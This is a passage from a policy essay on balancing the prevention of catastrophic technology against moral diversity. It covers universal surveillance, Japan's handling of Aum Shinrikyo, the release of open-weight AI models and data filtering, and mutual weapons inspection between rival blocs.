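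Bostrom also describes what could go wrong. An intolerant majority could use the system to impose its views on every part of life. People who know that everything they do is recorded may stop saying anything unusual. And if a world government came under a bad ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal something better. That would lock in its values, which the hedge is meant to prevent. The system would also be an ideal tool for anyone staging a coup, who could use it to find their opponents.

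Universal surveillance would therefore be justified only if a black ball had appeared, or was clearly about to, and narrower measures could not contain it. The evidence on AI and biology does not show that these conditions are met. Governments can instead monitor the few places where dangerous work happens, along with groups that have already tried to kill large numbers of people.

Japan responded to Aum in this narrower way. In 1997 an official commission refused to ban the sect under a law against subversion, and in 1999 Parliament passed a law that allows officials to inspect the premises of groups that have committed mass murder. Aum's successor groups still have followers, who can practise their religion but not in secret.

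### Whether to release model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. This helps preserve moral diversity, because a community can adapt an open-weight model, as the makers of SEA-LION did, and keep its version if the developer later changes the original. Open release also makes a coup harder, because fewer capabilities remain exclusive to a few companies.

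People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and use it where nobody can monitor them, and the developer cannot take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Open models can therefore provide an attacker with most of the same help about a year later, so the safeguards on closed models mainly give people time to build other defences. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would shorten that time.

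Defenders of open release often say that a new model adds little to the risk from models already available. This is a fair way to judge one release, but it can be misleading for a series of them. If each of 15 releases raises the risk by 5% over its previous level, the total risk roughly doubles, although each increase looks small.

There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, proposes several levels of openness, depending on how safe developers have shown a model to be and where the risks lie. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Safety Report cites research in which this was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training, though filtering can also remove useful knowledge.

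Filtering suits the hedge well because a community that wants to use a model to teach its children and discuss its moral tradition loses almost nothing if the model contains little information about dangerous viruses. Before publishing any capable model, developers should remove its safeguards and test what it can do, since attackers will do the same. Models that prove safe without safeguards can be open to everyone. For the rest, Forethought's proposal to share access among several independent institutions is better than leaving them to one company.

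### War between blocs with different values

Rival blocs could devastate the world even if nobody in either bloc wanted to. Bostrom calls one version of this danger "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers had submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so neither gained much by attacking first. If a technology had made the submarines easy to find, each side might have attacked just because it feared the other would.

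Competition can also lead a bloc to take risks that endanger everyone. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and would have needed ten more years to rule this out. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

Forethought lists a greater risk of conflict among the drawbacks of moral diversity. Blocs with very different values may find it harder to trust each other or agree on a compromise. But sharing an ideology does not guarantee peace. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, and they fought on their border in 1969. Bostrom gives Finland and Sweden as an example of countries whose attitudes to each other would make a first-strike weapon much less alarming. Two countries can have such attitudes without agreeing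 about religion, family life or the good society.

The number of armed blocs probably matters more than the number of value systems. Two blocs form a single pair that could go to war, while ten form 45. But a value system does not need its own army to survive, and many can exist under one defence alliance. A single arsenal would remove the danger of war between blocs, but whoever controlled it could impose their values on everyone. A few blocs that can inspect each other's weapons are safer than either one bloc or many.

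Mutual inspection reduces diversity only a little because the inspectors look at weapons, not schools or churches. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Neither country had to adopt the other's political system. Blocs could inspect each other's large AI data centres and robot factories in a similar way, which would also help them notice if a faction within a bloc was secretly building an army.

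Inspection between blocs will not catch a small group with a homemade weapon, so each bloc still has to restrict the means of making one within its own territory. Agreement can also be very slow. The superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986, and decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament, although both sides knew the danger. Blocs should therefore negotiate inspections before any of them has a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, because a bloc that expects to win has little reason to let inspectors in.
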